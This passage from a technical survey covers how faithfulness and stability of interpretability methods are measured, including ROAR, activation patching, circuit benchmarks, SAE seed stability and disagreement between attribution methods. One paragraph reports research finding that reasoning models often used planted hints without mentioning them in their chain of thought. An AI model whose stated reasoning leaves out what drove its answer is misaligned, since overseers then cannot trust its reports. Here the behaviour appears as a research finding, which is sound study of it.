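LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. It agreed with people little better than random scores did, but removing the words it chose affected the model most. Attention agreed with people best, so anyone judging the methods by plausibility would have picked it. Attention beat the random baseline on film reviews, but only barely on a dataset of factual claims to be checked against a text. There, its comprehensiveness was 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random scores, and its sufficiency was 0.122, the same as random.

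All these measures can give a correct explanation a low score when parts of the input have the same effect. If a message contains both "prize" and "winner", and either is enough for the filter to block it, removing "prize" alone changes nothing. An explanation that names only "prize" then has a comprehensiveness of zero, even though the filter responds to that word. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this weakness to the assumption that parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption they describe but don't endorse. Researchers can reduce the problem by removing groups of related words, or by also reporting sufficiency, since "prize" on its own would still get the message blocked.

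### Inputs the model has never seen

Removing part of an input may lower the model's confidence because the altered input is strange, whether or not the missing part was important. An email with its key words cut out is unlike any email in the filter's training data, and a photograph covered with black squares is unlike an ordinary photograph. The random baseline partly corrects for this, because random removal makes strange inputs too, but cutting out the main nouns may leave a stranger message than cutting out a few random words.

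*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tries to fix this problem with a method called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). Researchers use an explanation method to rank the pixels in every image of a dataset, replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with a constant value, and train a new network on the altered images. Images with missing pixels then resemble the new network's training data. If its accuracy is much lower than the original's, the missing pixels must have contained information that the new network couldn't get from the remaining pixels.

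Some methods have done very poorly on ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. With integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepSHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Guided Backpropagation had also failed the test with randomised weights, so it has done poorly on two quite different tests.

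Retraining takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal and trained three networks for each combination, a total of 120 training runs. The researchers used CIFAR-10 because they didn't have the computing resources to do this on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Retraining a large language model would be even harder.

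Retraining also means that ROAR measures a series of new networks. As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, the results therefore reveal more about which features matter in the dataset than about the particular network that needed explaining. Suppose the original filter relies on "prize" and ignores "winner", although the two usually appear together. When researchers remove "prize" and retrain, the new filter can learn to use "winner" and stay accurate. A correct explanation of the original filter would then get a bad score.

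*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the removed pixels can give the new network an additional cue. If a saliency map marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognise. A blurred map leaves a less informative outline, which may be one reason why smooth maps score well. In the CIFAR-10 study, smoothing the maps from the researchers' own method improved its score to match those of the two best methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related measure called ROAD.

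ROAR is therefore most useful for claims about which features carry information in a dataset. For a claim about one trained model, researchers should test that model and remove words in more than one way, such as deleting them, replacing them with a neutral placeholder and replacing them with ordinary words from other emails. If removing the words the explanation ranks highest has a larger effect than removing random words, and the margin is similar for each method, the difference is unlikely to be caused by the strangeness of any one kind of input.

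### Patching activations

For claims about a network's internals, researchers can avoid strange inputs by borrowing activations from another real input. This is called activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations.
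2. The corrupted run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the saved one from the clean run.

If the model now answers "Paris", the component evidently carries something important about the Eiffel Tower. To measure how much, researchers often use the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". The patching effect is the share of the lost difference that the patch restores:

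$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch has reversed half of the drop in the logit difference for "Paris" that the corruption caused.

The result depends heavily on how the prompt is corrupted. Some researchers add random noise to the model's representation of "The Eiffel Tower" instead of naming another landmark. An influential study had used noise to conclude that language models recall facts mainly in their early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible when they swapped the landmark. Across their settings, the peak was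 two to five times higher with noise than with swapping.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the mechanism being studied. Their evidence comes from a well-studied task in which a model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name. On normal sentences, the attention heads that copy the name into the answer gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. With noise, they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the wrong one. Noise also made one head that is known to help with the task appear to harm it. They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that the earlier results were illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping produced a sharper peak than noise did.

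The choice of metric also affects which heads researchers find. Some heads reduce the probability of the right answer, and researchers who measure effects in probability can miss them. In one experiment, the probability of the correct name was only 0.03 in the corrupted run. A harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most, too little to stand out, whereas the logit difference could fall much further. The choice of which name to corrupt changed the result as well. When the researchers corrupted the second mention of the subject, John, they missed most of the heads that copy the answer, but almost every technique found all three of these heads when they corrupted the first mentions of both names.

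Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in similar words where possible, measuring the logit difference, and repeating the test with different words corrupted. They also advise patching single layers before groups, because patching several layers at once typically gave a peak at least 20 per cent higher than the sum of the separate effects. Lan and colleagues suggest using several sets of prompts and reporting how much the outcome varies. Different corruptions can trace different information, so two results that look inconsistent may both be correct answers to slightly different questions. A paper that gives only one result should report which question that result answers.

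### When is a circuit faithful, complete and minimal?

Patching finds components one at a time, but a circuit is a claim about many components working together. To test it, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, score this as

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

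Here $m$ is a logit difference, $\mathcal{N}$ is the whole network, $\mathcal{C}$ is the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the network with all its components ablated. If $m$ is 5 for the whole network, −3 with everything ablated and 4.2 for the circuit, then $f$ is 7.2 / 8 = 0.9, which means the circuit recovers 90 per cent of the behaviour.

A score above 1 is possible, because a network may contain components that work against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out will do better than the whole network. Whether that is good depends on the claim. For a researcher who wants the components that support a behaviour, a higher score is better. If she wants to describe everything the network does on the task, 1.2 is as bad as 0.8. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for both purposes, so they split it into two measures:

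$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)\big|\,dk$$

$\mathcal{C}_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the network's connections. The circuit performance ratio should be high, and the circuit-model distance should be near 0. Each estimate uses ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. A method therefore can't score well just by returning most of the network, which would be faithful but explain very little.

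A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose two components of the spam filter can each detect payment requests, and either is enough to block a message. A circuit containing only one of them would be faithful but would leave out half of the mechanism. To test completeness, researchers can remove the same parts from both the circuit and the whole network and compare the results. If they remove the component in the circuit, the circuit fails but the filter still blocks messages using the other component, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

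A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. In Lan and colleagues' version, removing any single component must make the circuit match the network less well. This requirement conflicts with completeness when components are interchangeable. A complete circuit for the filter includes both detectors, but removing either one alone changes nothing, so the circuit would fail this test. Researchers should also test components in groups before calling any of them unnecessary. Different circuits may fit a behaviour equally well, so a circuit that passes all three tests may not be the only one.

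### Testing a step in a calculation

Sometimes researchers claim to have found a particular quantity inside a model. Suppose they think that a model adds 17 and 25 as people do at school, by adding 7 and 5, writing down 2 and carrying 1. They also think they know which of the model's features store the carried digit. They can test this with an interchange intervention:

1. They run the model on "30+47", which carries nothing, and save the features in question.
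2. They run it on "17+25" with the saved features put in place of its own.
3. They work out what the school method would give if it forgot to carry the 1, which is 32 instead of 42.

If the model also answers 32, that is evidence for the claim. It is a demanding test, because the model has to make a specific mistake. Researchers repeat it over many pairs of sums, and the interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model's answer matches:

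$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,c) \in \mathcal{D}} \Big[\,\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow c}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b)\,\Big]$$

$b$ is the base input, and $c$ is the input that supplies the replacement. $\mathcal{H}$ is the proposed method of calculation, with a variable $X$ that is the carried digit in this example. $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, with features $\Pi$. The square bracket equals 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise.

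This measure also needs a baseline. If both sums carry a 1, or neither does, the swap should change nothing, so features with no effect would pass. In the addition test of Mueller and colleagues, about a quarter of the pairs should need no change, so these features would score about 25 per cent.

Mueller and colleagues also discard every example where the model gets either the base input or its replacement wrong. This makes the results easier to interpret, but the scores then don't show whether the proposed method explains the model's mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg would want an explanation to cover those mistakes too. A paper that discards such examples should report how many.

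### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark found

MIB has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables such as the carried digit. Its four shared tasks are the John and Mary task, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one with simple questions about colours and the other with school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Participants develop their methods on public data, and the organisers score the methods on a private test set so that nobody can tune a method to the test questions.

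The best circuit method overall uses gradients, computed in several small steps, to estimate the effect of patching each connection. Its circuit-model distance (lower is better) on the name task in GPT-2 was 0.03, against 0.75 for random circuits. The distance was 0.00 against 0.75 on arithmetic in Llama, and 0.22 against 0.74 on the harder science questions. One published method that doesn't intervene on the model scored worse than random circuits in 3 of 11 combinations of model and task, so random circuits are a useful comparison.

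Patching each connection exactly did not always give better circuits than the faster methods that approximate it. Exact patching scored 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. It is slow, so Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples, which may be part of the reason. They also point out that the effects of removing single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together.

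The benchmark includes one small network trained to contain a known circuit, so the methods can be checked for whether they find the right connections. On this network, the method with the best overall faithfulness scores had an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing, and the highest AUC of any method was 0.81. A method can therefore find a circuit that reproduces a behaviour very closely and still be far from perfect at identifying the true connections. This is only one artificial network, but it is the only case in the benchmark with a known answer.

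In the second track, the best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the network's activations that behave like the proposed variable. SAE features did no better than single neurons. For example, when the variable was the position of the right answer to an easy science question, SAE features in Gemma-2 averaged 54 per cent across layers, compared with 63 per cent for neurons and 76 per cent for distributed alignment search.

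The winner, distributed alignment search, had an advantage because it trains its directions to maximise the same measure that the benchmark uses for scoring. A flexible enough search might find directions that pass the test for almost any proposed variable, and Lan and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this kind of evidence can become too permissive to be informative. But for the carried digit, distributed alignment search averaged only 31 per cent in Gemma-2, which Mueller and colleagues consider no better than chance, and 54 per cent in Llama. These models may not carry digits at all, or they may represent the carried digit in a form that the method can't find.

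Later entries have improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked well for finding circuits. In the second track, methods that allow non-linear features made substantial gains. But more flexible methods make the worry about permissiveness more serious, so their designers should also report how well the methods score on a variable that the model is known not to use.

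### Written reasons and chains of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer, so it needs testing like any other explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

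This is a good test because the experimenters know from the comparison that the hint changed the answer, so an explanation that doesn't mention the hint has left out something important. But a model that does mention it could still have misdescribed the rest of its reasoning. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may be quite different for newer ones.

### When the measures disagree

Two measures of faithfulness can rank the same methods differently, so a paper that reports only one may favor a method that does worse on the other. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) tested several explanation methods on ImageNet using two measures, insertion and deletion. Both measures come from RISE, which was also one of the methods tested. RISE had the best insertion score, at 0.50 against 0.28 for DeepLIFT. On deletion, where lower is better, DeepLIFT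 scored 0.014 and RISE 0.044.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that insertion favours maps that spread their scores widely, because it starts from a black image and these maps add useful secondary details early. Deletion starts from the real image and favours sharp maps. The researchers prefer deletion because its early steps stay close to the real input. That is sensible, but they acknowledge that their own method does best on deletion.

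Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, studied the problem on a much larger scale, applying 20 measures to 17 explanation methods on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. Eleven of the measures were for faithfulness and the rest were for robustness and complexity. For each method, they tested whether the measures agreed on its rank more than they would by chance. For four methods, including DeepLIFT, the measures did so in only about 27 per cent of cases on images. For some other methods, they agreed in a large majority of cases. The amount of disagreement was similar across datasets and types of network, so researchers can't avoid it by choosing a different dataset or network.

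The 27 per cent figure may slightly overstate how much the measures disagree, because a statistical test on 11 or fewer measures per property can easily miss moderate agreement. Even so, a paper that reports one or two measures has a good chance of getting a different ranking from a paper that uses others, and its authors may be tempted to choose the measures that favour their method.

Klein and colleagues recommend using many measures, ranking the methods on each, and reporting the average rank and its spread. This makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result. But an average treats all the measures as equally valid, and several of them share a weakness because they remove parts of the input. If seven out of ten measures favour blurry maps, a blurry map will have a good average rank and a small spread. Researchers should still decide beforehand which measure best suits their claim, then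 use the others to see how much the result depends on that choice.

### What to report

Jacovi and Goldberg think that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never exist, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They would rather know how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. To show this, a paper should report:

- the measure, and why it suits the claim: for example, comprehensiveness for "the filter depends on these words", sufficiency for "these words are enough", and interchange-intervention accuracy for "these features store the carried digit";
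- exactly what replaced the removed words, pixels or activations, including the corrupted prompts, and whether another reasonable replacement gives a similar result;
- the same measure for random words, random circuits or features that do nothing, averaged over several draws;
- the scores for all the cases tested, including those in which the model was wrong, with their spread and the share that did no better than random.

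An average can hide many failures. A mean margin of 0.45 could come from an explanation that works moderately well on every message, or from one that works very well on half of them and not at all on the rest. An administrator needs to know which, because she sees one message at a time. Zhou and colleagues found that such failures are common on some genomics tasks, which is another reason to show the whole distribution.

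A sufficient report on the spam filter might read: "We tested 1,000 blocked messages, including 60 that the filter had blocked by mistake. Deleting the three top-ranked words lowered the spam probability by 0.48 on average, against 0.14 for three random words (20 draws per message), a mean margin of 0.34. The median margin was 0.38, and the margin was zero or negative for 17 per cent of messages. When we replaced the words with a neutral placeholder instead of deleting them, the mean margin fell to 0.25." Readers can see from the last sentence that about a quarter of the apparent effect depended on how the researchers removed the words.

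## How stable is an explanation, and do different methods agree?

A faithfulness score usually comes from one run of an explanation method, and a second run may give a different explanation. LIME, for example, alters copies of the input at random, so it might list "prize", "winner" and "urgent" as the main reasons the spam filter blocked a message, then list "prize", "click" and "free" when the administrator runs it again on the same message. The filter has not changed, so at least one of the lists is wrong about the three main reasons.

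Stability is how much an explanation stays the same when something irrelevant changes. Agreement between methods needs a separate test, because two methods can each be stable and still contradict each other.

### What to vary

| What changes | Example | Does the model change? |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Train a second SAE on the same activations | No |
| Data sample | Look for the circuit using another 1,000 messages | No |
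| Small input noise | Change "Hello" to "Hi" in the message | No |
| Hyperparameters (settings of the method) | Combine scores by their median instead of their sum | No |
| Wording of prompts | Rephrase every payment request | No |
| Retraining | Train the filter again on a different 70 per cent of the messages | Yes |

If the filter and the message stay fixed, any difference between two explanations comes from the method or from the data used to explain the filter. A retrained filter is a different model, so its explanation may change and still be correct. For example, if the original filter relies on "prize" and the retrained one on "winner", correct explanations would name different words.

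Researchers can separate these causes by explaining each retrained filter several times. If explanations of the same filter overlap by 0.9 on average and explanations of different filters by 0.5, most of the variation comes from retraining. If both averages are 0.5, the method is unstable even on a fixed model. Changes to the wording are harder to interpret, because the filter itself may process the new wording differently.

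### Measuring overlap and rank

Suppose two runs rank these words highest, in this order:

- first run: prize, winner, urgent, click, free
- second run: winner, prize, urgent, account, bank

The Jaccard index divides the number of items that two sets share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) divides by the length of the list instead, which gives 3/5, or 0.6, and calls this feature agreement. If a paper reports only "overlap", readers can't tell which of the two measures it used.

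Both measures ignore order. Average overlap, one of the measures in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025), does not. It takes the share of words in common between the top word of each list, then the top two, and so on, and averages those shares. Here the shares are 0, 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.6, which average 0.67. If the three shared words had come last in both lists, in the same order, average overlap would have been 0.29, while the Jaccard index would still have been 0.43.

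Rank correlation compares whole rankings. Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. If two runs rank the same five words, but the second swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, then $\sum d_i^2 = 4$ and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. In a long ranking, this formula penalises a swap between the 400th and 401st features as heavily as a swap between the top two. It therefore suits claims about the whole ranking better than claims about the main reasons.

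Readers also need to know what score chance would produce. If a dataset has only seven features, any two top-five lists must share at least three, so the lowest possible Jaccard index is 0.43. With 1,000 features, two random lists will usually share none, so 0.43 is far above chance.

### Reporting the mean over pairs of runs

Suppose researchers explain one message with 20 seeds, which gives 190 pairs of runs to compare. They find a mean Jaccard index of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across pairs. If they treated the pairs as independent, they would get a 95 per cent interval of about 0.50 to 0.54. But the pairs are not independent, because each run appears in 19 of them, so one odd run would lower 19 scores.

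A simple remedy is to match each run with only one other, which gives ten independent pairs. With the same mean and spread, the interval is about 0.43 to 0.61. A jackknife, which recalculates the mean with each run left out in turn, makes better use of the data. The paper could then report: "Across 20 seeds, the mean Jaccard index for the top five words was 0.52 (95 per cent interval 0.43 to 0.61), and the least similar pair scored 0.25." The researchers would still need to repeat this for many messages, because some explanations may be much more stable than others.

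### Does an accurate model have stable explanations?

Gan and colleagues tested stability on 25 public tabular datasets, ranging from measurements of iris flowers to gene activity in tumours. They covered two kinds of prediction, classification and regression, and two ways of finding structure without labels, clustering (sorting records into groups) and dimension reduction (compressing many measurements into a few).

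For prediction, they ranked features with 14 kinds of method, including linear models, random forests, Shapley values and several gradient methods for neural networks. They split each dataset at random into 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing, trained the models and ranked the features. They repeated this 100 times and compared lists of up to 30 top features. For clustering and dimension reduction, they also added random noise to the data.

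The rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the models' predictions. On one genetics dataset, ranking features by how much shuffling their values increased a random forest's error gave an average overlap above 0.9, but every other method scored below 0.3. No method was the most stable on every dataset. Simple models, which people often recommend because they are easy to read, did not always give more stable rankings than complicated ones.

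Gan and colleagues found no general relationship between a model's accuracy and the stability of its explanation. They plotted accuracy against stability for the different methods within each dataset, and most of the fitted lines were flat. They also found no significant association for each method across datasets. They conclude that researchers should test stability and report it alongside predictive performance.

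The recommendation is sound, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that accuracy and stability have "no association". The methods had similar accuracy on many datasets, which would make an association hard to detect, and the comparisons across datasets were noisy enough to miss a moderate one. The results do support the narrower conclusion that high accuracy does not guarantee a stable explanation, since models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in stability.

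The study also retrained the models on every split, so its scores combine changes in the models with instability in the explanations. An administrator deciding whether to trust an explanation of her current filter needs a test on that filter. The neural networks in the classification tests had only two passes through the training data, and longer training might have made their explanations more stable.

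### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations from one language model, in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the SAEs' initial weights. If SAEs recover the features a model uses, both SAEs in a pair should find the same ones.

An SAE's features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose had to match them between SAEs. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. They used an algorithm to pair the features one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, making the paired vectors as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity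 of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees.

The two SAEs trained on the small model Pythia 160M shared only 42 per cent of their roughly 32,000 features. The two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent. Even when the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

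Some of these unmatched features had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE could have missed the legal feature. Paulo and Belrose therefore describe an SAE's features as a pragmatically useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

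Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, followed this up with 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a similar one:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

A feature with matches in 76 of the other SAEs would score 0.8, and the average was about 0.75. Roughly half the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the others, and about a tenth reappeared in 5 per cent or fewer. These figures look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but they come from a different model and a different part of the network, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder vectors.

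The unstable features were also less important. They activated less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Switching off four times as many unstable features as stable ones harmed the SAE's reconstruction less. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other SAEs, but as a group they covered much the same region of the activation space in each SAE. This is possible because different sets of directions can cover the same region.

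More training did not eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Gerasimov and colleagues had more success when they pooled features from several SAEs and built a new SAE from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one. This method requires training several SAEs, and the researchers don't claim that a single training run could do as well.

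Stability alone is a poor basis for choosing an SAE. In an older design, 0.3 per cent of features were unstable, but the reconstruction captured only 83 per cent of the variation in the activations. A more recent design with a similar number of active features captured 89 per cent, but 9.8 per cent of its features were unstable. Stability also can't be inferred from good performance, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

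### Circuits from different samples of prompts

The same method can find different circuits in the same model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. Researchers score each connection on many prompts, average the scores and keep the connections with the highest averages. If the scores vary widely between prompts, a new sample of prompts may lead them to keep different connections.

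Across prompts, the exact effect of patching a connection in GPT-2 Small had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With a faster approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues then searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were the John and Mary sentences, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing a span of years with a later year.

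They used the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, to build a new one of the same size. They repeated the whole search on 100 such datasets. The mean Jaccard index between circuits, averaged over models and tasks, was 0.561, compared with 0.790 when they generated new datasets and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. The paraphrasing average leaves out the verb task, so the three averages don't cover quite the same experiments.

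The method's settings also affected which circuit it found. On the year task, the researchers tried seven configurations on one of the Llama models. Six produced circuits that gave a different answer from the full model on 19 or 20 per cent of prompts, so they were almost equally good by this measure. Yet one of the six had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. The low score is partly due to size. One circuit had 10 connections and the other 28, so the highest possible index was 10/28, or 0.36. But the two shared only three connections, so most of the smaller circuit was absent from the larger one.

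Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The index gives every connection equal weight, so a circuit could fail even if its core connections stay the same and only peripheral ones change. A paper should therefore also report how often each connection appeared. Circuits may be unstable because several of them fit the evidence equally well, though Méloux and colleagues note that instability alone doesn't prove this.

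A newer method reduces part of the problem. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) start from EAP-IG, a widely used method that changes the input in small steps and measures the gradient at each one. EAP-IG gives every step equal weight, even if the activation moves a long way in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moved:

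$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation after $k$ of the $K$ steps, and $g_k$ is the gradient at that point. Suppose the activation moves from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1, with gradients of 2 and 10. EAP-IG gives 6, and 5 of that comes from the gradient of 10, even though the activation moved by only 0.1 in the second step. CEAP gives 2.8.

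Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared every pair of resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were about as faithful. But CEAP did not make circuits stable across wordings. When the researchers found a separate circuit for each prompt in the verb task, the circuits in GPT-2 Small fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups.

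This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts. But they averaged scores over whole datasets, which may have hidden differences between individual prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. If so, the explanation should change with the template, and a paper that tested one template should claim a circuit only for that template.

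### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues studied disagreement between methods that score each feature's contribution to a single prediction. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen methods disagree. The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable.

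The researchers then compared six methods on two tabular datasets, one set of news articles and one of photographs. One tabular dataset, COMPAS, has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning they ranked the features in partly opposite orders. Feature agreement on the top five looked somewhat better, but with only seven features it could not fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71.

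The methods disagreed more on the news articles. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 words appeared in the same position in both lists. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions of the image or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

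Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of explanations that disagreed and asked which, if either, they would rely on and why. In 86 per cent of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The sample was small, but the result is worrying because people may use these explanations to decide which models to deploy. It would be better to test each method's faithfulness on the model in question, for example by removing the words the method ranks highest.

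### Do methods need to agree?

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Suppose a very simple filter scores messages like this:

$$\text{score} = 3 \times (\text{uses of "prize"}) + 1 \times (\text{links})$$

A message contains "prize" once and has five links. The gradient gives "prize" 3 and links 1, because one more "prize" would raise the score by 3 and one more link would raise it by 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives "prize" 3 and links 5, which are their contributions compared with an empty message. Compared with a typical message, which has six links and no "prize", the contributions are 3 and −1. All three results are correct answers to different questions, and they differ on which feature is most important and whether the links count for or against blocking the message.

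*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that differences like these, in how methods measure an effect and which baseline they use, are the main cause of disagreement. Krishna and colleagues' results partly support this. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This pattern is expected from the formulas, since only the second pair accounts for how much of a feature is present.

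*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that disagreement between two methods is informative only when both use the same baseline, the same kind of altered inputs and the same definition of a feature's value. If they also explain the same output and still disagree, at least one of the results is a poor estimate. The paper treats this as a separate problem from a single method giving different rankings across runs with the same settings. That instability can't be excused on the grounds that different methods measure different things.

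A data scientist who sees two charts labelled "feature importance" can't tell from the label which question each one answers. A paper should state the question its method answers, including the baseline, and explain why that question suits the user's decision. For example, an administrator may want to know why an email filter blocked one message when it lets ordinary mail through, so a typical genuine message would be a sensible baseline.

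Agreement is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because methods with similar formulas can share the same fault. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) even gives developers a way to control, during training, how much a model's explanations disagree. A model trained this way may be easier to explain, but we can't tell that from its high agreement score, because the training aimed to raise that score.

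### Stable but uninformative

A method that returns the same five words for every message has a Jaccard index of 1 across seeds, samples and retrained filters, but it doesn't explain why the filter blocked any particular message. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar problem with Guided Backpropagation. When they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, the method's maps stayed the same.

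Real results can also be stable but wrong. Gan and colleagues compressed and then clustered breast cancer data, and the clusters were moderately stable across repeats but matched the known categories no better than chance. Méloux and colleagues used seven configurations to find circuits in the Llama model. The circuits for the verb task overlapped much more than those for the year task, but the verb circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about three-quarters of prompts.

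Instability is often more informative than stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, but automatic labels for the features could still score well. The stability test therefore revealed a failure that the label scores would not have.

Pinto and Paquette call stability, meaning that similar inputs should have similar explanations, a prerequisite for faithfulness. This is reasonable only where the model treats those inputs similarly. If deleting one full stop makes the filter release a message it would otherwise block, a faithful explanation should change too. Researchers should also test whether explanations change when they should. They could train one filter to block messages because of a planted word and another to block them because of the sender's address, then check that the method gives different explanations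 for the two filters on the same message.

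## Could chance or a rival explanation produce the same finding?

An explanation can be stable across seeds and samples even if the network never learned what the explanation describes. Researchers can check for this by running the same method on a network they know has not learned it. If they get a similar result, the original finding was not evidence of learning.

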